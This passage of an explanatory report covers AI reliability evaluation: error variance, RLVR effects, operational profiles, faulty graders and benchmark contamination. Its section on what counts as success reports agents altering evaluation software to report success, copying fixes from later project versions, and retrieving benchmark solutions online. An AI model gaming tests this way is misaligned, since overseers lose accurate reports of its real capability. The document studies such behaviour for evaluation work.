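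Another claimed result is that reliability must fall as outputs grow longer. The printed version derives a minimum failure rate from a maximum error rate per token, which cannot be right because a model that never errs also stays within that maximum. The evidence for different ceilings comes from tests on which the five best models have similar scores. On writing tests these scores are often well below the maximum, as the theory predicts, but similar scores do not show that a better model is impossible. The useful part of the proposal is its distinction between context that somebody could supply and context that nobody could.

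### Bias and variance in model errors

If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the squared distance from a perfect result splits into bias and variance. For a question with success probability p, the average squared error is 1 − p, and

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance between runs. System A's error is all bias. System B has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09 on every question, so variance makes up 90% of its error.

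Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call this share "error-incoherence". They measured it in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and software repairs from SWE-bench. For the repairs, they applied the squared-error formula to each unit test. For the multiple-choice questions, their main measure uses logarithms of probabilities instead of squares, though other measures gave similar results. They also varied the worked examples in the multiple-choice prompts, so the variance for those questions includes sensitivity to the prompt.

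The share of error due to variance rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every task and leading model tested. Longer reasoning often indicates a harder question, but the pattern also held across runs of the same question. Runs with more than the median amount of reasoning were more incoherent than shorter ones, with similar accuracy. A larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

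In the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though these results were very noisy. Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors became rarer as models grew, which is compatible with this result because they used short factual questions.

The measure itself may cause part of the effect of size. A system with the same p on every question has an incoherence equal to p under the squared-error formula, so its incoherence rises as it becomes more accurate. This cannot explain the result for length, because accuracy was lower on questions that needed longer reasoning.

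Taking more samples may not find the right answer even when variance is high. If a model never chooses the right option but spreads its runs evenly over three wrong ones, a third of its squared error is variance. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32 and found that this reduced only the variance, as the formula for averaged scores predicts.

They infer that advanced systems are more likely to fail through unpredictable accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear targets, and they accept that bias could dominate if developers train a system towards a badly specified goal.

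### Whether reinforcement learning closes gaps

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR enables a model to solve new problems or only makes its rare successes more frequent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of university-level problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points with 128 attempts (pass@128). In another experiment, training raised pass@1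 from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

Both can happen because, after training, more questions had a success rate near 1 but more also had a rate of zero. RLVR had moved the models towards System A. Lucky guesses do not seem to account for the original models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the working for 25 school problems that an original model solved on fewer than 5% of runs, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Raising the trained model's temperature did not close the gap, so reduced randomness was not the whole explanation either.

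Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a falling total can hide real gains. They trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and tracked 265 problems that it had failed in all 256 runs before training. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of them at least once.

Most of those gains are weak evidence, because 43 of the 70 problems had exactly one success. If a problem's success probability has not changed, a single success across two sets of 256 runs is equally likely to fall in either set. With five successes, the chance that all fall in the second set is about 3%.

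The reported counts show more losses than gains. By the end of training, the model had at least one success on 38 of the 265 problems it had not solved before training, but none on 152 of the 711 it had solved. If training had changed nothing, gains and losses should be about equally common. Among changes of at least five successes, there were 3 gains and 32 losses.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues have stronger evidence that the narrowing is avoidable. When they trained only on problems that went unsolved in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above its original level on difficult tests. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on a 30-problem competition, a gain of three problems, but barely changed it on three larger tests. Each result comes from a single training run.

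In long tasks, it is hard to distinguish errors that more samples can remove from errors that they can't. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can bring a new problem within reach just by making familiar steps more reliable. If each of 20 independent steps succeeds half the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in a million runs, but if each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole solution succeeds in 12% of runs.

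Tests of new combinations of skills give mixed results. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on an arithmetic puzzle could solve larger puzzles with unfamiliar structures. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RLVR helped models progress from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but only if they had already learned from some two-part examples. *OMEGA* (2025) reports large gains on separate mathematical skills and almost none on problems that needed a new strategy.

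The clearest expansion in what a model can solve comes from training that adds material from outside the model. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its original version at every number of attempts tested. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that teacher guidance followed by reinforcement learning improved both pass@1 and pass@256. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that RLVR alone may narrow a model's abilities at first and extend them after prolonged training.

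In these experiments, standard RLVR mostly made models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce, though they lost some rare ones. The models in the detailed comparisons had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger training runs behind current leading systems. A model trained this way may be right more often on the first run but gain less from further samples.

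### A test for finding the cause

An operator can often find the cause of a persistent error with the following test:

1. Draw questions from actual use and run each one at least 20 times at the settings that users get.
2. Plot how many questions have each success rate, to separate systematic errors from random ones.
3. Calculate the accuracy of votes among more and more runs until it levels off, and list the questions that are still wrong.
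4. Read the wrong answers to those questions. Then change the wording, context, tools or model, one at a time, and run all the questions again.

Suppose a company tests an assistant that answers questions about travel expenses.

| Question | Right runs out of 20 | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who approves claims above £500? | 20 | None |
| 2. Can I claim a taxi from the airport? | 18 | "No" |
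| 3. How soon must I file a claim? | 17 | Various periods |
| 4. Are tips covered? | 16 | "Yes" |
| 5. Can I travel first class by train? | 15 | "Yes" |
| 6. Is a second suitcase covered? | 14 | "No" |
| 7. What is the mileage rate? | 0 | Last year's rate every time |
| 8. What do these 14 receipts add up to? | 0 | Many different totals |
| 9. Has my March claim been paid? | 2 | "Yes" |
| 10. My trip ended on 05/06. When is my claim due? | 6 | The same later date every time |

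The average accuracy is 54%. If the observed rates are the true probabilities, majority voting raises it to 58% with five votes and 60% with 25, where it levels off. Voting gets questions 2 to 6 right but lowers accuracy on questions 9 and 10. The operator then makes five separate changes, and the next table shows the number of correct runs out of 20 for the questions that voting cannot fix.

| Question | No change | Date written as "6 May" | Current policy added | Payment record added | Calculator added | Stronger model |
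|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Mileage rate | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Receipts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 13 |
| 9. March claim | 2 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 10. Due date | 6 | 20 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The assistant lacked current knowledge for question 7, arithmetic skill for question 8 and the user's payment record for question 9, and it misread the date in question 10. The operator could not have identified these causes from the wrong answers alone, since questions 7, 9 and 10 each had one dominant wrong answer. The operator should also check whether a score of zero comes from wrong answers or from refusals to answer. If the stronger model declined to answer question 9 on all 20 runs, it did better than the original, which usually gave a wrong answer.

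Small changes, such as the rise from 6 to 8, are probably chance. With 20 runs before a change and 20 after, the test used by Chen, Zheng and colleagues gives a 5.3% probability of a rise from zero to four successes if the change had no effect, and 2.4% for a rise to five. The second table contains 20 comparisons, so the operator should confirm any modest improvement with fresh runs. If no change affects an error, the reference answer may be wrong.

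Each cause needs its own remedy:

- For random errors, use voting or a reliable check.
- For missing or outdated knowledge, add retrieval, or have the system decline.
- For a missing skill, add a tool such as a calculator, or use a stronger model.
- For missing information, connect the relevant records or have the system ask the user.
- For ambiguity, have the system ask which reading the user intends, or prevent the problem with a form that accepts only one date format.

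*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) collects published results that support matching each remedy to a type of error. Running code removes most arithmetic errors, retrieval greatly reduces invented facts, and restricting output to a valid format removes format errors. The errors that remain after each remedy are mostly of other types.

They also propose that the errors of a system with a fixed purpose fall into a small, recurring set, so a few remedies can cover most of them. Some of their evidence classifies errors by symptom instead of cause. For example, two error types account for 86% of failures on one programming test, but one of them, AssertionError, typically means only that a program failed a test. The proposal applies only while the users, documents, tools and acceptance standards stay the same. In the example, the company would have to repeat the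 test if it changed its expenses policy or opened the assistant to staff in another country.

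## How gaps in tests and graders make reliability figures mislead

A confidence interval does not account for questions the test can never include, or for a grader that makes the same mistake every time. More samples narrow the interval without correcting either problem, so it can end up excluding the true error rate.

### The share of use that no test covers

Suppose that a test leaves out certain kinds of question, which make up a share w of real use. Let U be an upper bound on the error rate for the questions it covers. In the worst case the system fails on every untested question, so

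overall error rate ≤ (1 − w) × U + w.

The table shows this bound for w = 2%, with U from the rule of three.

| Error-free trials on the covered questions | U | Bound on the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2.98% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 2.001% |

No number of trials on the covered questions can bring the bound below 2%. A few trials on the missing ones can. If the system answers 300 of those without an error, its error rate on them is at most about 1%. Together with 3,000 clean trials on the rest, this lowers the overall bound to 0.12%. (Each of the two bounds holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%.)

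The formula is pessimistic, since few systems fail every question of an untested kind. But an evaluator who assumes a lower failure rate on those questions needs a reason from outside the test.

The evaluator also has to estimate w, the share of requests that the test doesn't cover. Suppose reviewers read 500 requests drawn from a system's logs and find ten that match nothing in the test. The best estimate of w is 2%, but its 95% upper bound is 3.4%, which raises the overall bound to 3.5% when U is 0.1%. This bound still doesn't account for requests from future users who differ from current ones.

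### Finding faults and estimating failures

Zhao argues that reliability is a property of a model together with its users and their conditions of use, so a model has no error rate of its own for a benchmark to measure. On this view, an evaluator can only estimate how often particular users will experience a particular kind of failure.

Zhao distinguishes two purposes of testing. Developers use debug testing to find failures and repair the faults behind them, so they favour hard or suspicious inputs. Acceptance testing estimates how often the system will fail in use, so its inputs should follow the operational profile. Zhao compares debug testing to a driving lesson, in which the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner finds difficult, and acceptance testing to the driving exam.

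A count of faults is a poor guide to reliability because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites a 1984 study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years, on average. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

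Scores on difficult benchmarks can misstate the error rate users will see. Suppose a system fails on half of all hard questions and never on easy ones, and hard questions make up 2% of real use. A benchmark of hard questions would show an error rate of 50%, while users would see 1%. Importance sampling can correct for the extra hard questions, but only if the evaluator knows how common each kind is in real use.

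A benchmark can also contain too few difficult cases. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined τ-bench tasks in which a simulated airline customer presses the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. An airline whose customers argue more than the simulated ones would find GPT-4 Turbo much less reliable than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

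Zhao uses a hypothetical customer-support assistant that answers billing questions to show what an acceptance test would decide. The company will accept the assistant only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. The test gives an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, so the company does not accept it, although the true rate may well be below 2.5%. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would produce these figures. If the observed rate stayed at 1.8%, the company would need roughly 1,400 conversations to bring the upper bound below 2.5%.

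### When nobody knows the profile exactly

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, a group that includes Zhao, developed a method in 2025 that builds the operational profile into the calculation. The assessor divides the system's use into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into subdomains. If θ_ij is the success rate in subdomain j of domain i, then

overall success rate = sum over i of W_i × (sum over j of Ω_ij × θ_ij),

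where W_i is the share of all use that falls in domain i, and Ω_ij is the share of that domain's use that falls in subdomain j.

The method estimates each θ_ij with Bayesian statistics, updating a prior distribution with the test results. Subdomains of the same domain share a prior, so results in one also affect the estimates for the others. Experts rarely agree on one exact prior, so the assessor specifies a range. The software repeats the calculation for many priors within that range and reports the lowest and highest results.

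More test results can remove most of the uncertainty that comes from the prior. In a simplified case with one subdomain, suppose a system answers 18 of 20 questions correctly, and the assessor considers any Beta(α, β) prior reasonable if α and β are between 1 and 3. The estimated error rate is (2 + β)/(20 + α + β), which ranges from 12.5% to 20.8%. With 1,800 correct answers out of 2,000, the range shrinks to 10.0–10.1%.

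Uncertainty about the profile does not shrink in this way. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested models on two sets of reading questions, BoolQ (yes-or-no) and RACE-H (multiple-choice, high-school level). GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the BoolQ questions correctly but only 55.2% of those in RACE-H. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% on BoolQ and 84.0% on RACE-H. The next table applies three of the paper's mixes to these scores.

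| Share of RACE-H questions in use | Error rate of GPT-4o | Error rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 51.7% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

Suppose the assessor considers every share between 10% and 90% equally plausible. The middle 90% of the resulting error rates runs from about 14% to 40% for GPT-4o and from 11% to 15% for Sonnet 4.5. Sampling error would widen both ranges slightly. Testing more questions from the two sets would hardly narrow them, because they mostly reflect the assessor's uncertainty about what users will ask. The paper allows the weights to be probability distributions, as in this example, but its theorems assume fixed weights.

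GPT-4o's low score on RACE-H is somewhat suspect. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored higher, at 82.0%, yet the paper describes GPT-4o's RACE-H curve as the higher of the two, which contradicts its table of scores. An error in running or grading the test could explain the low score. The method would not detect such an error because it assumes a perfect grader.

The paper suggests building a realistic profile by sorting requests from the system's logs into subdomains, counting the requests in each, and repeating the count as use changes. Its own experiments mostly set the weights in proportion to the number of questions in each dataset, which may not match anyone's actual use.

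### The case for public benchmarks

Public benchmarks put the same questions to every model, so models are easy to compare and other people can check the comparisons. Zhao accepts that benchmarks are valuable for comparing models, tracking progress and noticing when an update has made a model worse. Zhao also accepts them as evidence of reliability if their questions match the intended use, or if somebody can justify the connection between the questions and that use.

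Building a usage profile from logs is often impractical. A company that has not launched its product has no logs. An established company may have few records of rare but important requests, privacy rules may restrict what it can read, and users who give feedback may not be typical. Zhao's proposed framework would deal with these problems, but nobody has validated it as a whole, and it does not fully cover agents.

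Sometimes one model ranks above another under every profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used four datasets, two on coding and two on reading, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o-mini on all four. On those scores, Sonnet 4.5 has the lower error rate for any mix of the four kinds of question. Claude Haiku 3.5 beat Sonnet 4.5 on RACE-H but trailed it on the other three datasets, so the choice between those two depends on the mix. Some of the leads are under one percentage point and may be due to chance, but the same reasoning applies to any benchmark that reports a separate score for each kind of question. Users can weight those scores to match their own mix, which they can't do with a single average.

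A small private test has a wide confidence interval, so a buyer can reasonably use public scores to choose a few candidates and spend the testing budget on those. Public scores still don't measure how often the chosen system will fail in the buyer's own work.

### Faulty tasks and answer keys

Even a test with the right mix of questions misleads if its grader is wrong. For example, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Kirgis and colleagues checked all 50 before they learned of that audit and found 25 flawed. In nine, the expected actions were inconsistent with the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

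When Kirgis and colleagues removed the flawed tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The flawed tasks were half of the total, so the average on them must have been 1.6%, which means the agents almost never passed those tasks in all five runs. Many of these failures would have looked like systematic errors by the agents, because they recurred from run to run.

Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the 26 sound tasks and found that calibration changed most. An agent appears overconfident when it solves a task and reports high confidence but is marked wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because a task counts as perfectly consistent if a faulty answer key marks the agent wrong every time.

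SWE-bench Verified is a programming benchmark that contains 500 real software issues and uses tests to check whether a model's repair is correct. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems before the company chose the 500. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject some correct solutions. Those problems make up 16% of the benchmark. A perfect programmer who had never seen the original repairs might fail many of them, so an error rate below 16% may largely reflect faulty tests.

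OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set built in a similar way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company later used software to examine the tasks, the models' attempts and the records of their failures. It judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes these tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading.

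If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80%, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Either some broken tasks are still solvable, or the model had some knowledge of the expected solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a separate audit of the whole set that classified 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable. Some of these tasks had tests that required the exact class names used in the original repair. The two audits may be compatible, because a task can be broken without being unsolvable.

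The number of faulty questions reported in other benchmarks varies widely. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used software to look for faults in 168 benchmarks. It reported major problems in 137 of the 500 questions it checked from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but in only 5 of the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond. An automated audit can itself be mistaken, so these counts help identify where closer checking is needed but do not replace the statistical correction for grader error described earlier.

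### Audits that check only failures

Several of these audits concentrated on answers that the grader had rejected. Kirgis and colleagues developed their method from tasks that almost no agent had solved, and OpenAI selected problems that o3 often failed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 runs by agents that operate web browsers and other software. All of the runs had been recorded as failures, and the paper acknowledges that such a sample cannot show how often the graders accepted wrong results. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) audited a data-engineering benchmark by checking tasks that a single agent had failed.

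An audit that checks only failures can raise a score but never lower it. Suppose a grader passes 60 of 100 runs, and an audit of the 40 failures finds ten that should have passed, which raises the score to 70%. But if ten of the 60 passes should have failed, the true score is still 60%, and the audit has replaced a correct figure with a wrong one. To avoid this, the auditor also has to check a random sample of passes.

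*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier project, UTBoost, whose additional tests for SWE-bench exposed incorrect repairs that the original tests had accepted. Human graders also miss some errors, particularly on difficult questions, according to a study of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM model families that Zhao cites. Several human or model judges may agree because they share a bias, so Zhao recommends calibrating them against cases that experts have audited.

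### What counts as success

A grader can apply its rule perfectly and still measure something other than what the user needs. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software project maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench. A passing solution may be badly written or hard to maintain. If success means a repair the maintainers would accept, a system with an 80% pass rate succeeds on only about 40% of tasks.

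Agents can also reach the required result by breaking the rules. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that copied a fix from a later version of the project and agents that altered the evaluation software to report success. Evaluators disagree about how to score such runs, and their choice can greatly change the result. The research organization METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

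Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, where a shortcut may not exist. They are replying to people who think any success should count, however the agent achieved it. A customer who buys a system to repair new faults has no later version of the program for it to copy from, so a copied repair should count as a failure for that customer.

### Questions the model has already seen

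If a benchmark's questions and answers appear in a model's training data, the model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Evaluators call this contamination. Suppose a system is right on 80% of new questions, but a fifth of the test questions were in its training data and it always gets those right. Its score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 84%. With 10,000 questions, the 95% interval runs from 83.3% to 84.7%, which excludes the system's 80% accuracy on new questions. Newly written questions can reveal the difference if they are as difficult as the old ones.

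OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that leading models had seen some of its problems in training. The problems and their original fixes come from public software projects.

An agent with access to the web or to a project's full history can also find the answer during the test. This effect is easier to measure, because the evaluator can remove the access and rerun the test. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports an experiment by Cursor, which makes AI programming tools. In June 2026, Cursor used an agent to review how Claude Opus 4.8 had solved SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and concluded that the model had retrieved 63% of its successful repairs instead of working them out. When Cursor closed off the project history and restricted internet access, the pass rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had a similar drop.

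The score fell by 14 points, much less than one would expect from the 63%. The model retrieved repairs for about 55% of all tasks, so it could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those without looking up the answer. Restricting internet access may also have removed legitimate help, such as documentation. The 14 points are therefore only a rough estimate of how much retrieval had inflated the score.

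### The same question in different words

Users rarely phrase a question exactly as it appears in a benchmark. Zhao treats this variation in phrasing as a second layer of the operational profile. The first layer describes how often each request occurs, and the second describes how often it is expressed in each way, including differences in format and language.

Suppose users express a request in ten equally common ways, and a system always answers nine of them correctly and always fails on the tenth. Its error rate on the request is 10%. An evaluator who picks one wording at random and runs it 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no errors, and would calculate an upper bound on the error rate of about 3%. If the evaluator instead picks a wording at random for each run, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 runs is about 0.003%. The second test requires no more runs, but somebody has to supply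 the wordings.

When Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task five ways in the tests described earlier, agents lost between 4% and 24% of their accuracy. Newer models were generally slightly less sensitive to rewording, but not consistently. Zhao also cites an extreme case, published in 2024, in which changing only the format moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a now obsolete model, by up to 76 percentage points.

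Neither result measures how often users would see a failure, because the experimenters chose the variations. A rewording can also change the meaning by accident. "Cancel my booking" and "I'd like to cancel my booking if there's no fee" may require different actions, and a grader that requires the same action for both would mark the agent wrong because of the evaluator's mistake. Zhao therefore wants evaluators to check that each variation preserves the request and that real users would plausibly write it.

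### Changes to a deployed model

A company that uses a model through an online service may not know when the provider changes the model or the software around it. Even if the model's weights stay the same, the provider may alter the hidden instructions, the filters or the software that decides which model handles a request. Zhao cites a 2023 comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only a few months apart. This shows that such changes can happen, but the comparison is too old to show how large they are now.

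An average score can miss a change that matters to an operator. Suppose System A, which always fails on the same tenth of questions, now fails on a different tenth. Its score is still 90%. But if the operator has been sending the original tenth to a person, the combined error rate of system and person rises from zero to 10%.

To detect such changes, the operator can keep a fixed set of questions, run each several times, and compare the results with earlier ones, question by question. If the system answered a question correctly on all 20 runs last month and incorrectly on all 20 today, chance is not a plausible explanation. This test does not estimate the error rate, since the fixed questions may not represent current use.

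### What a reliability claim must state

Zhao proposes that evaluators attach a record to every reliability claim so readers can see what the claim covers and when it expires. The following record is an invented example for a billing assistant like Zhao's.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | Billing questions that customers sent between March and May 2026, sampled at random from the logs in the customers' own words |
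| Failure criterion | Materially wrong advice, disclosure of private data, or a false report that the problem is solved. Passing the customer to a person is not a failure |
| Grader error | In an audit of passes and failures, the grader missed a fifth of the failures and rejected no acceptable answers |
| Questions and runs | 2,000 different questions, one run each, every run in a new session |
| Settings | Temperature 1, with the same instructions, search tool and filters that customers get. No retries or voting |
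| Untested share | 2% of questions, which were not in English |
| Result | 20 recorded failures |
| Date and version | Tested from 1 to 5 June 2026 on a named version of the model. The claim lapses if the model, instructions, tools or customers change |

The recorded error rate in this test is 1%, with a 95% upper bound of 1.45%. Because the grader records only four fifths of failures, the bound on the actual failure rate is 1.45/0.8, or about 1.8%. Counting the untested 2% of questions as failures raises the bound to 0.98 × 1.8 + 2, or about 3.8%. This calculation assumes that the grader's miss rate and the untested share are known exactly. If they are estimates, their uncertainty raises the bound further.

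Readers can also use the record to adapt the result. A company that receives a tenth of its questions in other languages can replace 2% with 10%, which gives a bound of 11.6% if its English-speaking customers ask similar questions. It could then test the assistant in those languages before using it.
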